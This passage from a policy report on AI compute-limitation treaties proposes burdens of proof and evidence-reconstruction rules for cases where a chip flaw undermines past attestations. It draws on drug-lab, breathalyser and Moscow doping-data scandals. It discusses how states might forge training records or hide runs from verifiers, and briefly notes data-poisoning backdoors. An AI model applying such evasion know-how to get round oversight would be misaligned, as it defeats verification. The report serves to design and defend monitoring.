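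Instead, the court required the prosecutors to act first. Within 90 days they had to review their lists and move to dismiss every case that they could not or would not prosecute again. For each conviction they wanted to keep, they had to certify that they had enough evidence, apart from Dookhan's certificate or testimony, that the substance was an illegal drug. They could rely on a new test of the sample, a positive field test, or an admission that the defendant had made before Dookhan signed the certificate.

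*Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach* (2017) announced in April of that year the dismissal of 21,587 cases in Massachusetts. The dismissals don't show that so many people were innocent, because prosecutors had little reason to spend money on these cases. Most of the convictions were for possession alone, and nearly all the defendants had served their sentences. But almost nothing happened until the duty to act first moved from defendants to prosecutors, and then almost all the convictions were dismissed. A negotiator who concedes the burden of production as a technical detail could be largely deciding the outcome against their own side.

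The second scandal involved the Alcotest 9510, a device for measuring alcohol on a driver's breath. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023) describes how the rules became stricter as more information came out. In February 2017 a judge found that the state's testing office had no written procedure for calibrating the devices before September 2014. He presumed that results from devices calibrated before then were unreliable, but prosecutors could still show that a particular device had been reliable.

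Then it emerged that the office had intentionally withheld 432 calibration worksheets that recorded failures. A court had ordered it to hand over all its worksheets, but it had supplied only 1,976, of which 11 recorded failures. The judge extended the exclusion of test results until the office could show that it had reformed, which it did on 18 April 2019. In *Hallinan*, the higher court conclusively presumed serious government misconduct in the cases of about 27,000 defendants and barred their breath tests from any new trial. It again refused to dismiss all the cases, since a police officer's observations or a failed sobriety test might still prove that someone had driven drunk.

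Poor calibration had led only to a presumption that prosecutors could rebut. The presumption became conclusive in large part because of concealment.

### If a treaty party built or ran the flawed component

Suppose a company in A designed the flawed chips. The Massachusetts cases suggest that A should bear the loss of the evidence, so A could no longer rely on its attestations. B could still rely on its own attestations against A, unless A had independent evidence that they were false. Without this rule, a state could sell its rival a defective device and then use the defect to accuse the rival of a violation.

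The cases don't support going further and presuming that A made a forbidden run. The courts presumed misconduct in the laboratory and left other questions, such as whether a driver was drunk, to other evidence. They were also protecting individuals from the state that had accused them, and criminal law accepts that some guilty people will go free. A presumption against A would protect another state with its own interest in the result.

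Because A designed the chips, it is more likely to have known of the flaw. In the earlier illustration, doubling the chance that A knew raised the probability that it had cheated from 10.4 to 19.1 per cent. The increase gives B more reason to inspect A, but 19.1 per cent is still well below the illustration's 50 per cent threshold for suspending A's benefits.

A would probably object that its government had not designed anything. In *Scott*, the court held the state responsible for Dookhan's misconduct even though there was no sign that prosecutors knew about it. But the court did so only when deciding whether defendants could withdraw their pleas, and left open whether the state was liable for anything else. An AI agreement could adopt the same limit and attribute a company's flaw to its home state only when deciding who loses the benefit of the evidence, without accusing the government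 of forgery.

The rule should also apply to the verifier. In Cankaya's design, neither side has to trust the other's chips, so some of the equipment that checks A's work could come from B. If B's equipment is faulty, B shouldn't be able to hold the missing evidence against A. If both states chose a component made by a company in a third country, such as an ordinary commercial chip, a fault in it isn't a reason to presume that either state violated the agreement.

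The penalty should be much heavier for a state that knew of the flaw and hid it. Suppose A's chip maker told A's government about the flaw in year two, and the government kept it secret until the researcher found it in year five. B could reasonably presume that A's attestations from year two onwards were unreliable and refuse to let A rebut this. If A had reported the flaw within a month, it should keep the chance to show that particular attestations were sound. Otherwise, the state most likely to learn of a flaw first would have the most to lose by admitting it.

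## Requiring parties to rebuild the evidence

The third rule starts with no finding about whether the parties complied during the four years. A and B must each produce the evidence they still have, including evidence that doesn't help them. The accuser keeps the burden of persuasion, as under a presumption of compliance. But if a party fails to produce evidence it should have produced, it takes on that burden for the missing part of its record.

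This splits the work sensibly, since A holds most of the evidence about its own chips and B is the one alleging a violation.

### How the burdens move

No treaty contains exactly this procedure, but A and B could follow it in six steps:

1. Notice. The joint body tells both states what the flaw is, which years are in doubt and which records they must keep. From that day neither may delete those records, even under a rule that used to allow it.
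2. Declaration. Each state lists the records it has, the records it has lost and how it lost them, and what its officials and companies knew about the flaw.
3. Production. Each state hands over its records or opens them to inspection.
4. Challenge. The other state points to particular gaps or contradictions. It can't simply object that the records might be false.
5. Reply. The state under challenge explains the gap or produces something more.
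6. Finding. The joint body decides each challenge separately.

Suppose A's logs for one site show 3,000 chip-years of work in year two, but the electricity bills suggest 5,000. B challenges the logs, and A has to answer. A says that a faulty cooling system used the extra power and produces the repair invoices. If the joint body finds this explanation about as believable as B's suspicion, B loses, because it still has the burden of persuasion. If A had ignored the challenge, that burden would have moved to A for the 2,000 chip-years in dispute, but not for the other 198,000 in its record.

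A would lose the dispute over those 2,000 chip-years if it then failed to persuade the joint body. The joint body should find only that A failed to account for them. Finding that A trained a forbidden model would repeat the mistake made about Iraq.

If B reads A's declaration before submitting its own, it can tailor its own to match what A can check. The two states could avoid this by exchanging hashes of their declarations before either reveals the text.

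### When a missing record counts against a party

In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith wouldn't return them. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them and showed otherwise. This adverse inference kept the goldsmith from profiting from the doubt he had created.

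B can draw an adverse inference against A only if A had a duty to keep the record, had control over it, and failed to produce it without good reason. It seems fair to make B show that the duty existed and A explain the loss, since A is the one who knows what happened.

Deliberate destruction of records is the clearest case. It looks worst after notice, when A knows exactly which records B wants, but it is nearly as bad if A's officials knew of the flaw and wiped the logs before anyone else found out.

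Routine deletion is different if the agreement allowed it and A had not yet received notice. A then had no duty to keep the logs, and compliant states and violators would have deleted them on the same schedule, so the loss should not change B's estimate.

Accidents are harder to judge, because anyone can claim one. A should be able to show that it reported the loss when it happened, and that traces of the accident exist outside its control, such as a fire brigade's report. Carelessness is a reason to move the burden of persuasion to A, but it is weak evidence that A cheated. American federal courts have made a similar distinction for electronic records since 2015. A judge can tell a jury to assume that lost data was unfavourable only after finding that a party meant to deprive its opponent of the data. If the party was merely negligent, the court can take milder steps to repair the harm.

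A state may also have the record and refuse to show it on security grounds. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain withheld naval orders as secret, and the International Court of Justice declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events showed. In *Diallo*, the same court expected Congo to demonstrate its security reasons. An AI agreement could make only limited use of the Corfu Channel approach, because almost every training log contains something a government could call secret.

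A better answer is *managed access*, which lets inspectors see enough to settle the question while the host protects the rest. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern some other way.

Managed access also makes a refusal more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of violators would refuse to open their files, and that 10 per cent of compliant states would also refuse because they feared espionage. Violators are then eight times as likely to refuse, so a refusal raises B's probability that A cheated from 10.4 to 48 per cent. If managed access reassures most compliant states, so that only 2 per cent still refuse, a refusal raises that probability to 82 per cent, which in the earlier illustration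 is enough for B to suspend A's benefits but not to withdraw.

An adverse inference can't establish more than the missing record could have shown. If A wrongly destroyed six months of logs from a site with 5,000 chips, the logs covered 2,500 chip-years, less than a third of what a forbidden training run requires. B can't infer from that loss alone that the site trained a forbidden model, however suspicious the destruction looks.

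### Telling a technical error from cheating

In Cankaya's design, B picks some of the hashes it holds, and A has to supply the records behind them. If a record is missing or doesn't match its hash, A fails the challenge outright. If the record matches but re-running the work gives a different result, there are several possible explanations, including a false description by A and a fault in the equipment, and an investigation follows. An investigation also follows if the two states' checking computers produce conflicting results.

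Failing A outright is reasonable for records that A has to keep for as long as B can ask for them. It would be much too harsh for logs that A was allowed to delete, so the rule needs a clear retention period.

Cankaya proposes an agreed escalation of disclosure to determine whether error or malice caused the mismatch. He does not specify what an investigation would involve, which he calls partly a political question, and asks readers to suggest a procedure that draws on experience with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

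A and B could rebuild the evidence in small steps. A first re-runs the computation in the failed record on other machines. If the mismatch remains, A shows inspectors the records just before and after the failed one, then lets them question the engineers who were on duty, and finally admits them to the site. Each step exposes more of A's secrets, so it makes sense to take the next one only if the last left real doubt.

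Cankaya also asks for testing that shows how often honest systems fail. Suppose such tests show that one sound record in a thousand doesn't reproduce. If B checks 20,000 of A's records, it should expect about 20 failures, and 25 would not be unusual. Eighty failures would need an explanation, and even 20 might if they all came from one site on one weekend.

If the last step still leaves a mismatch unexplained, the burden of persuasion decides the outcome, so the parties don't have to classify the mismatch as error or malice. B loses if A cooperated at every step, and A loses if it stopped cooperating without good reason.

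### The Moscow laboratory data

The rule assumes that what a party produces is genuine. Russia's anti-doping laboratory in Moscow is the best-documented case in which it wasn't.

Besides the swapped samples at Sochi, McLaren found that the Moscow laboratory had been hiding positive tests. When a first screening suggested that an athlete had doped, a deputy sports minister could order the laboratory to "save" the athlete. The laboratory then reported a negative result and falsified its database. To find out who had benefited, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) needed that database and the raw output of the laboratory's instruments. WADA (2021) reports that the Russian authorities refused for years to hand these over, saying that investigators had sealed the data for a criminal inquiry.

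According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of much of the database in October 2017. In September 2018 WADA reinstated RUSADA, Russia's national anti-doping agency, which it had declared non-compliant in 2015. In return, RUSADA and the sports ministry had to "procure" the authentic data for WADA by the end of the year. WADA told both that it classed this condition as critical.

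A WADA team arrived in Moscow on 17 December but left without the data because the two sides couldn't agree on the terms of access. The same day, someone at the laboratory set the database system's clock back to 2015, deleted at least 450 backups, overwrote the empty disk space so that nobody could recover them, and deleted the log of these commands. Between 1 and 9 January, almost 20,000 more files and folders disappeared. On 8 January, someone replaced the whole database with an older version, then tried to restore the correct date but typed 1 August by mistake.

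WADA's team copied more than 23 terabytes between 10 and 17 January. On 16 January, while the team was still on site, someone backdated a second server and wiped one of its disks.

Someone had also tampered with staff messages in the database, editing three, fabricating ten and deleting 25. The new messages made it look as if Rodchenkov and a colleague had faked positive tests to extort money from athletes. The deletions protected a former colleague who had testified against Rodchenkov.

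WADA's experts found these changes mainly by comparing the database with the whistleblower's copy, and RUSADA objected that nobody could verify that copy. But the experts had also recovered deleted fragments from the Moscow data that showed the original wording of the three rewritten messages and matched the copy. Under questioning by counsel, RUSADA's own expert could not explain how text from the earlier copy could have got into the deleted space of the later database if that text had never been genuine. The panel could then rely on the copy for the other 35 messages.

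The Russian side described most of the changes as routine maintenance of an unstable system. One explanation for deleting the backups was a lack of disk space, but the disk was about 93 per cent empty. The system administrator who gave the maintenance explanation didn't appear for cross-examination, reportedly because he had pneumonia, and the panel gave his statement very little weight. The panel also found it implausible that, just before WADA copied the data, anyone would do so much to it without recording the work and telling WADA, and this was enough by itself to reject his account. A state that claims that an accident happened after notice should expect the same response.

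In October 2019 the sports ministry sent WADA more data to support these explanations. WADA's experts found signs that someone had altered it only days before, and RUSADA did not rely on it at the hearing.

The burden of proof stayed with WADA. It had to show non-compliance on the balance of probabilities, and the panel said WADA had met even the stricter standard of Swiss law. But WADA only had to prove that the data wasn't authentic, not that any particular change had hidden a doping case, although the panel accepted that some test records had changed.

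WADA didn't have to prove that RUSADA had altered anything either, and it never alleged this. RUSADA (2021) complained that it had never had access to the data. The panel accepted that RUSADA depended on others, but held that it had undertaken to secure a result and was liable for failing. Otherwise a government could corrupt the evidence and its anti-doping agency could plead ignorance. In January, RUSADA (2021) announced that it disagreed with the findings but would not challenge the award.

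An AI agreement could impose the same duty on a state for records that its companies hold. This relaxes the requirement of control, so a breach would better justify penalizing the state for failing to produce evidence than inferring that it made a forbidden run. The duty would be fairer to A than it was to RUSADA, because a government can usually compel its companies, whereas RUSADA could not compel Russia's investigators.

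Russia was penalized for failing to produce authentic data. For two years it could not host the Olympics or world championships, and its athletes could not compete at them under its flag. WADA had asked for four years. It had also wanted athletes to prove that the manipulation did not implicate them before they could compete. The panel refused because athletes might have had to search 23 terabytes of data for nothing, while WADA already had the data and could bring cases itself. Russian athletes had faced a similar requirement for the 2016 and 2018 Games, but the panel distinguished those Games because WADA did not yet have all of this data.

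The case did not cover the original doping scheme because, as WADA explains, its powers to punish national agencies came into force in April 2018 and did not apply retroactively. A and B would have a similar problem if they created a duty to produce records only after the flaw was found. They could still agree to one then in return for keeping the agreement in force, much as RUSADA accepted the condition in return for reinstatement.

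The forgery partly worked. The panel said that nobody would ever know how many athletes and officials had escaped detection, and WADA regretted that athletes could compete without clearing themselves. A guilty state may prefer to forge evidence again if the penalty for forgery is milder than the penalty for the violation it hides.

But the reconstruction partly worked. The Star's *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA* (2026) reports 302 sanctions against 291 athletes, based on the Moscow data and stored samples. WADA says it recovered large amounts of the altered or deleted data, according to SwimSwam's *Seven Russian Aquatic Athletes Among More than 300 Sanctioned*. It probably would have recovered much less without the whistleblower's early copy to compare with. For A and B, hashes the two states exchanged at the time could serve much of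 the same purpose.

### Three parties under three rules

Suppose a third state, C, belongs to the agreement and uses the same flawed chips. Each of the three has declared 50,000 chips. A kept all its logs. B lost a third of its logs under a deletion rule in the agreement. C has its logs but refuses to open them, and has rejected managed access without giving verifiable reasons.

| | Presume compliance | Presume violation | Require reconstruction |
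|---|---|---|---|
| A kept everything | Treated as compliant | Cleared if its proof succeeds | Cleared if its records survive challenge |
| B lost a third, as permitted | Treated as compliant | In breach | No breach found, but a third of its record stays open |
| C refuses access | Treated as compliant | In breach | In breach of the duty to produce, and must now prove compliance |
| Encourages beforehand | Letting records lapse | Keeping everything, but hiding flaws | Keeping required records and opening them |

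A paid to store four years of logs, but the presumption of compliance leaves it in the same position as C. If parties must rebuild the evidence, A can use its logs to show that it complied. An earlier illustration assumed that a compliant state with good archives could prove its compliance 90 per cent of the time, and that a violator could appear to do so 5 per cent of the time. On those assumptions, success would reduce the probability that A cheated from 10.4 to about 0.6 per cent.

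The presumption of violation treats B no better than C, although B did nothing wrong. B's missing third covers about 67,000 chip-years, enough for eight forbidden runs, so the surviving two-thirds cannot clear it. B would then be rational to refuse access too, since opening its logs would reveal secrets without helping its case. A rule meant to obtain evidence from states could therefore lead them to withhold much of it.

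Under reconstruction, B has a reason to open its remaining logs. If a third of its record is missing and a forbidden run was equally likely to fall in any third, clean logs for the other two-thirds would lower the probability that B cheated from 10.4 to about 3.7 per cent. But a cheat who knew the deletion schedule could have timed the run so that its logs would soon be deleted, and then the clean logs would be almost no evidence of compliance. The parties could reduce this weakness in the rule by choosing at random, after the work is done, which logs a state may delete.

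C might be hiding a forbidden run, or it might be protecting a military project that the agreement allows. Under reconstruction, C can keep its secret if it accepts the consequences of not producing the evidence. Neither presumption would have given the other parties much reason to offer C managed access, because C's status would already be settled.

### Cost, secrets and poor archives

Rebuilding four years of evidence is expensive. WADA spent $1.27 million investigating the alterations to the Moscow data, and the panel ordered RUSADA to repay it. If A had to re-run 1 per cent of its work, all 50,000 of its chips would be busy for about two weeks. The parties can reduce the expense by sampling, and by making a challenger pay for any challenge that turns up nothing. They would also need to limit the number of challenges, because a rich state might be willing to pay to keep a rival's data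 centres busy.

A more serious objection is that rebuilding the evidence could expose secrets. Daley points out that even aggregate attestations may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival can store data now and analyse it with better tools later. Opening four years of logs at once could reveal much more. He wants monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He admits that it is still conjecture whether anyone can achieve this against a hostile government.

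Cankaya's design would limit the exposure, because computers belonging to each state would examine the sampled records inside A's building and, if they found nothing wrong, release little more than the hashes B already had. The design is promising for old logs as well as new ones, but both states would first have to build and test the equipment. If they wait to do this until a flaw appears, they may have to choose between protecting secrets and obtaining evidence when they are least inclined to trust each other.

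The same duty is also heavier for a state with poor archives. A country whose largest companies already log everything can answer most challenges from existing records, while another may have to search old drives in a dozen partly closed data centres. The Moscow panel's treatment of the athletes gives some support for shifting the search to whoever can do it better. The joint body could therefore lend staff, or could itself gather outside records such as electricity bills.

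Excusing inadequate archives altogether would give states a reason to keep them inadequate. It would be better to require every party to keep a minimum archive from the first day, with richer parties paying part of the cost for poorer ones. A state that meets the minimum and still can't answer a challenge has not failed its duty, so the burden of persuasion stays with its accuser. A state that took the money but didn't keep the archive would not get this protection.

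## What counts as sufficient reconstruction

Once A and B have produced their remaining evidence, the joint body must decide whether it is enough. It seems reasonable to call reconstruction sufficient if it lowers the chance that A cheated from 10.4 per cent, in the earlier illustration, to about the 1.1 per cent that B accepted before the discovery. This standard would restore B's earlier level of assurance without demanding more of A than the agreement did.

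### Four tests

No AI agreement defines adequate replacement evidence, but four tests follow from what the flaw did to the old evidence.

The evidence must be independent of the broken component. Some methods that look new would still depend on it. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a procedure for checking a record of a training run against the finished model, and an early step rejects any record whose attestations don't come from known software. If the flawed chips made those attestations, a forged record would pass that step.

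The evidence must also be fixed early enough that nobody could have written or altered it after learning what account it had to support. A commitment made at that time achieves this, and so does a copy held since then by someone outside A's control.

A reconstruction must cover the whole exposure window at every site. A training run on 30,000 chips takes a little over three months, so even perfect logs for three and a half years are not enough if the unlogged part of the window is long enough for such a run.

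Finally, the evidence must be sensitive to the violation, meaning that it would probably look different if A had made a forbidden run. Evidence can be genuine, old and complete without being sensitive. For example, a delivery note for 10,000 chips would be the same whether or not A later used them for a forbidden run.

The table applies the tests to the main sources, for a rule that limits the size of training runs.

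| Source | Independent | Fixed in time | Covers the window | Sensitive to a forbidden run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored records that match commitments | If the recording device was | Yes | From the first commitment | Only if someone checks the content |
| Re-running sampled work | Yes | Only if A committed to the records | Through random sampling | Yes, if A described the work falsely |
| Training transcripts and checkpoints | Usually | Only if A committed to them | Declared runs only | Partly |
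| Chip purchase and location records | Yes | Yes, if others hold copies | Usually | No |
| Electricity and cooling data | Yes | Yes, if the supplier holds them | Usually | Only if the run is large enough |
| Satellite images | Yes | Yes | In patches | No, but they may reveal a hidden site |
| Staff interviews | Yes | No | In patches | Yes, if someone knows and talks |
| Intelligence | Usually | Sometimes | In patches | Yes, but others can't easily check it |

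No single source passes all four tests, so A will need a combination in which one source covers another's weakness.

### Hardware records, images and people

Sellers and shippers hold copies of chip records that A cannot rewrite. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a directory that tracks each chip from the factory to its current owner and makes the last known holder responsible for any that disappear. At the time, fewer than two dozen factories could make the necessary chips, so there were few starting points to watch. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites. Chip records also establish the total amount of computing that the other evidence has to account for.

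Archived satellite images can show when A built a hall or added cooling equipment. Baker and colleagues treat images as a supplement because a state could put a data centre underground, under water or in a building disguised as something else. They add that hiding one has its own risks. Few companies have built data centres under water, for example, so a state that hired one would give that company's staff something to report.

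Staff may know things that no log contains. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, excluding the people who built and maintained the data centres. A secret run could use a smaller team, and automation may shrink teams further.

Interviews about year two will suffer from poor recall and coaching. B can learn more from them by showing engineers what A declared about their own projects and asking whether it is right. Baker and colleagues sketch a procedure for whistleblower programmes in which an employee reads the declarations on a computer whose screen neither side's representative can see. An engineer who has never heard of a forbidden run could still notice that a project declared as using 5,000 chips never had more than 2,000.

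Intelligence might provide the most direct evidence, but B may be unwilling to reveal how it got the information, and the joint body can't simply take B's word. Intelligence is probably most useful for choosing where to look. If B's agencies suspect one site in one month, B can challenge that site's records for that month without saying why, and the joint body can then rely on the records rather than the intelligence.

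### How a retroactive challenge works

In Cankaya's proposed design, network taps separate from the AI chips record the work. Suppose someone sends a question to a model on one of A's machines in year two, and B challenges the record in year five. The procedure would run as follows:

1. The tap sees the question and the answer pass along a cable, mixed with other traffic. It hashes the traffic in batches without interpreting it.
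2. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so that both states receive the same ones. Each state notes the time of arrival on its own clock and stores the hashes.
3. A recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap sent out nothing else. It keeps the copy and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.
4. In year five, B picks some of the hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link into a sealed room in A's building.
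5. A supplies the traffic behind those hashes, the manifest entries and the settings needed to repeat the work.
6. Computers that belong to A, B and a third party each check that the traffic matches the hashes. Then they run the work again from the same inputs.
7. They compare the new output with the old one and check whether the agreement allowed the work.
8. If the computers agree with each other, a short verdict leaves the room. When nothing is wrong, it need contain only the hashes that B challenged.

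Both states have held the hashes since year two, so any later change to the evidence would be detectable. The evidence is independent if the taps don't contain the flawed component. Cankaya wants each tap to consist of several simple devices that come from different supply chains and check each other.

Sensitivity is harder to achieve for a limit on training. A tap on a data centre's outside link captures questions, answers and files, but most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the cluster. Cankaya says monitoring training would require either a perimeter as large as the whole cluster or taps on the much faster links within it. With outside taps alone, B could confirm what the chips were doing when they served users, but A would have to account for the rest of the chips' time in some other way.

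A missing record has to count as a failed challenge, or the sampling would not work. Suppose B challenges 149 records and one of them would expose a forbidden run. If A could say without penalty that this record was missing, B's chance of catching A would fall from 95 per cent to almost nothing.

A and B had no complete system of taps. If A had sent B monthly hashes of its job logs, as in the earlier example, they could start at the fourth step and use the logs instead of recorded traffic.

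### Repeating a training run

To repeat part of a training run, the verifier needs a *training transcript*. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) defines this as the training data, the information needed to repeat the training, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. In principle, B could use the transcript to repeat the whole run and check whether it produces the same model. That would take as much compute as the original run, so the paper requires a practical method to use far less.

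*SciCheck* (2026) describes a spot-check that counts as sufficient reconstruction. The developer divides the training run into short segments, hashes the checkpoints and publishes a combined hash. A random draw then selects some segments, using a number that nobody could have known when the developer published the hash. For each selected segment, the verifier restores the starting checkpoint, repeats the training steps with the same data, and measures how far the result is from the ending checkpoint. The two will be almost the same if the developer ran the segment as claimed, but not if the developer never computed it.

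The result is slightly different because computers round numbers. Adding a long list of numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a skilled forger may be able to keep a forgery within that tolerance.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the differences for a model with 1.6 billion parameters by fixing the order of every sum and of the training data, which slowed training somewhat. Anyone can repeat a single training step on ordinary hardware, including another make of chip, and get the same digits. Such reproducibility would be a good requirement for future runs, but A can't apply it to year two, because a developer has to build it in before training starts.

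Exact repetition is easier for models that are answering users. Cankaya argues that it need not slow the model down if the operator records the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. His demonstration used a small model and slow software, so the effect on the speed of large models remains uncertain.

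The verifier can even repeat old work on the flawed chips, because the flaw lets a chip sign false statements but doesn't stop it from doing arithmetic. In Cankaya's design, the machine that repeats the work is never given the answer A claimed, and a separate, simpler computer compares the two results. A compromised chip without access to the claimed answer could hardly produce it without doing the computation.

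### How many records to check

B doesn't need to check many records to find a large violation. If a violation fills a share *f* of the records, one randomly chosen record misses it with probability 1 − f, and *n* records all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. For B to be 95 per cent sure of catching it, that probability must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f).

Suppose A has 100,000 chips, twice as many as before. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that on average. Together they perform about 5 × 10^27 operations in four years, so one forbidden run of 10^26 operations is about 2 per cent of the total. The formula gives 149 records. If the checks would detect only half of the violating records that B draws, f is effectively 1 per cent and B needs 299 records.

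| Situation | Effective share | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of catching one run, 100,000 chips | 2% | 114 |
| 95% chance, 100,000 chips | 2% | 149 |
| 95% chance, but checks recognise half the violations | 1% | 299 |
| 95% chance, 1,000,000 chips | 0.2% | 1,497 |

The first row matters because reconstruction needs about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation. If a violator would fail nine times in ten and a compliant state would always pass, a clean result lowers the probability that A cheated from 10.4 to about 1.1 per cent. A clean result from 149 records lowers it to about 0.6 per cent.

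These numbers hold only if B samples chip-hours rather than a list of files. A training run might occupy 2 per cent of A's chip-hours but only one line in a list of 10,000 jobs, or no line at all if A left it out. B should pick a random chip from the inventory and a random hour from the four years, then ask A what that chip was doing then.

A single failure shouldn't settle the matter either. If one honest record in a thousand fails to reproduce, as the earlier illustration assumed, a compliant state facing 149 checks has about a 14 per cent chance of at least one failure. B therefore needs a second step before it draws any conclusion.

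Baker and colleagues list steps for handling ambiguous findings in an appendix. The verifier first asks for clarification, then investigates the suspicious area more closely, for example by sampling more records there. It can then use more intrusive methods, ask the prover to switch off some of its computing clusters, and impose partial penalties. This is a sensible order for dealing with a failed check, but Baker and colleagues don't specify how much evidence would resolve the doubt or who loses if the evidence runs out.

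The figure of 299 assumes that each false record has an independent 50 per cent chance of being exposed. That is questionable, because a forger who has found a way to beat the check may beat it every time. If there is an even chance that A has such a method, B's probability that A cheated will not fall below about 5.5 per cent, however many records B samples. Shavit notes that other researchers have already forged training records that passed the check first proposed for such records.

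B can still make forgery risky. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that the prover has to commit to its transcript without knowing which tests it will face. B can also apply tests invented after A committed its records, so a forgery made in year two would have to pass the tests available in year five.

Random sampling is much less useful against small violations. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few pieces of data can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model, and that partial checks may miss it. If one record in a million showed the violation, B would need about three million samples for the same 95 per cent chance of finding it. An agreement that restricts what goes into a model, as well as how large a run can be, therefore needs much more complete records.

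Shavit did a related calculation for inspecting chips rather than records. For a state with 100,000 chips, inspecting about 60 a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations within a month of its end. Inspectors would look for traces of the model saved by the chip's own software and for signs of tampering. This is a good reason to continue inspections, but they would have given poor protection against A and B's flaw if someone could exploit it without leaving physical marks.

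### What electricity records can exclude

A state can hide a forbidden run by describing it as permitted work or by leaving it out of the records. If the state describes the run as permitted work, the electricity bills look right but the logs are false, and repeating a sample of the logged work may reveal this. If it leaves the run out, it is claiming that the chips were idle, and the electricity bills may show that they were not.

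Electricity companies' records are independent of the flaw and hard for A to change, but converting kilowatt-hours into operations is difficult. Baker and colleagues report that a chip's useful output can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of its theoretical maximum, depending on the work and on how well the software is written. Weather also affects output, and Meta saw its throughput vary by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day while training Llama 3.

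Meters on each server would give better estimates than a whole site's electricity bill, which also covers cooling and ordinary computers, but meters installed now can't measure what the servers used in year two. Cooling records are a useful check on the bills, but some data centres evaporate a lot of water and others use almost none, so a low water bill may not be evidence of low electricity use. Inspectors would also have to rule out hidden cables and generators that supplied unbilled power.

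Suppose B nevertheless estimates A's computing to within 3 per cent, and the error is constant in size and direction. If A performed 5 × 10^27 operations over four years, 3 per cent of that is 1.5 × 10^26, or one and a half forbidden runs. Electricity data alone therefore cannot exclude one run, even with accuracy that would be impressive in practice.

Balancing the figures each year would let B see a run completed within that year. The run would add 10^26 operations, or about 8 per cent of the year's total, while one year's error is about 3.8 × 10^25. A could stay within the error only by spreading the run over at least three years, and by then other developers would probably have overtaken the model.

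Separate balances for each site help more, if the error stays at 3 per cent. Suppose A has ten sites with 10,000 chips each, which makes 40 site-years. A could hide less than 4 × 10^24 operations in any one site-year, so it would have to spread the run over at least 27 of them. The sites involved would need to exchange training data, so the network records that some sites kept could become important.

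If a second estimate of the total also has a typical error of 3 per cent, unrelated to the error in the electricity data, the average of the two is typically off by about 2.1 per cent, which is still slightly more than one run. Measuring the constant error and removing it would be better. B could watch A's chips perform known work for a month, compare the result with the bills, and correct the old estimates. If this brought the error down to 1 per cent, the remaining error would be 5 × 10^25 operations over four years, or half a run.

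B also has to check how much computing A's permitted work needed, since A could hide a run by exaggerating that amount. Repeating a sample of the work shows how much it really needs.

### Hidden sites and old machines

The calculations so far cover only chips that B knows about. At an undeclared site, about 2,000 chips running for four years, or 8,000 running for one, would be enough for a forbidden run. No sample of A's logs could include them, and their electricity wouldn't appear on the bills of declared sites. B would have to rely on chip records, images, interviews and intelligence. Chip records are incomplete, because companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023 without any directory of them, and Shavit doubts that governments could find them all. Joint findings should therefore state whether they clear only A's declared sites or A as a whole.

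Repeating old work may also require the type of chip it first ran on. Suppose B's 149 samples each cover one minute of a job on 10,000 chips. Repeating them takes about 25,000 chip-hours, which a joint cluster of 1,000 similar chips could finish in little more than a day. But if nobody has kept any chips of that type, B may have to imitate them in software. One expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that imitating an AI chip takes around 10,000 times as much computing as using one. At that rate, the same samples would take some 28,000 chip-years, more than three forbidden runs' worth of computing. B could instead use newer chips and tolerate larger differences in the results, but this would make forgery easier.

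### Which records to keep, who keeps them and for how long

The checks determine which records A needs to keep. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives a good starting point for training runs: the versions of the data, code and supporting software, the settings and random seeds, the type of chip and its drivers, the start and end times, and hashes of the logs and the finished model. The paper's method stores some of these only as hashes. B can use a hash to check a record but not to repeat the training run, so A also has to keep the originals.

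A has to keep records of small jobs as well as large ones. As Shavit explains, a verifier who finds traces of an unknown model can't tell whether it came from a large or small run unless the prover supplies the matching transcript. Random seeds are also worth keeping because they help show that a run didn't continue an earlier one.

The retention period for logs should depend on the equipment. A flaw can put evidence in doubt back to the first day of a chip's use, so a rule that lets A delete each log after three years would leave no logs from the early part of a long window. It would be better to start the retention period when the last chip of that type leaves service. The number of years after that is a judgement about how late a flaw might be discovered, and this report uses five as an illustration.

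| Record | Who should keep it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and their times of arrival | Both states and a third party | Permanently |
| Job logs for every chip, including idle time | The prover | Five years after that type of chip leaves service |
| Training data, settings and checkpoints | The prover | The same, in full or as a random reserve |
| A set of old chips with their software | The joint body, under seal | The same |
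| Electricity, cooling and chip delivery records | The supplier, with copies for the joint body | The same |
| Inspection reports and interview notes | The verifier, with copies under joint seal | Permanently |

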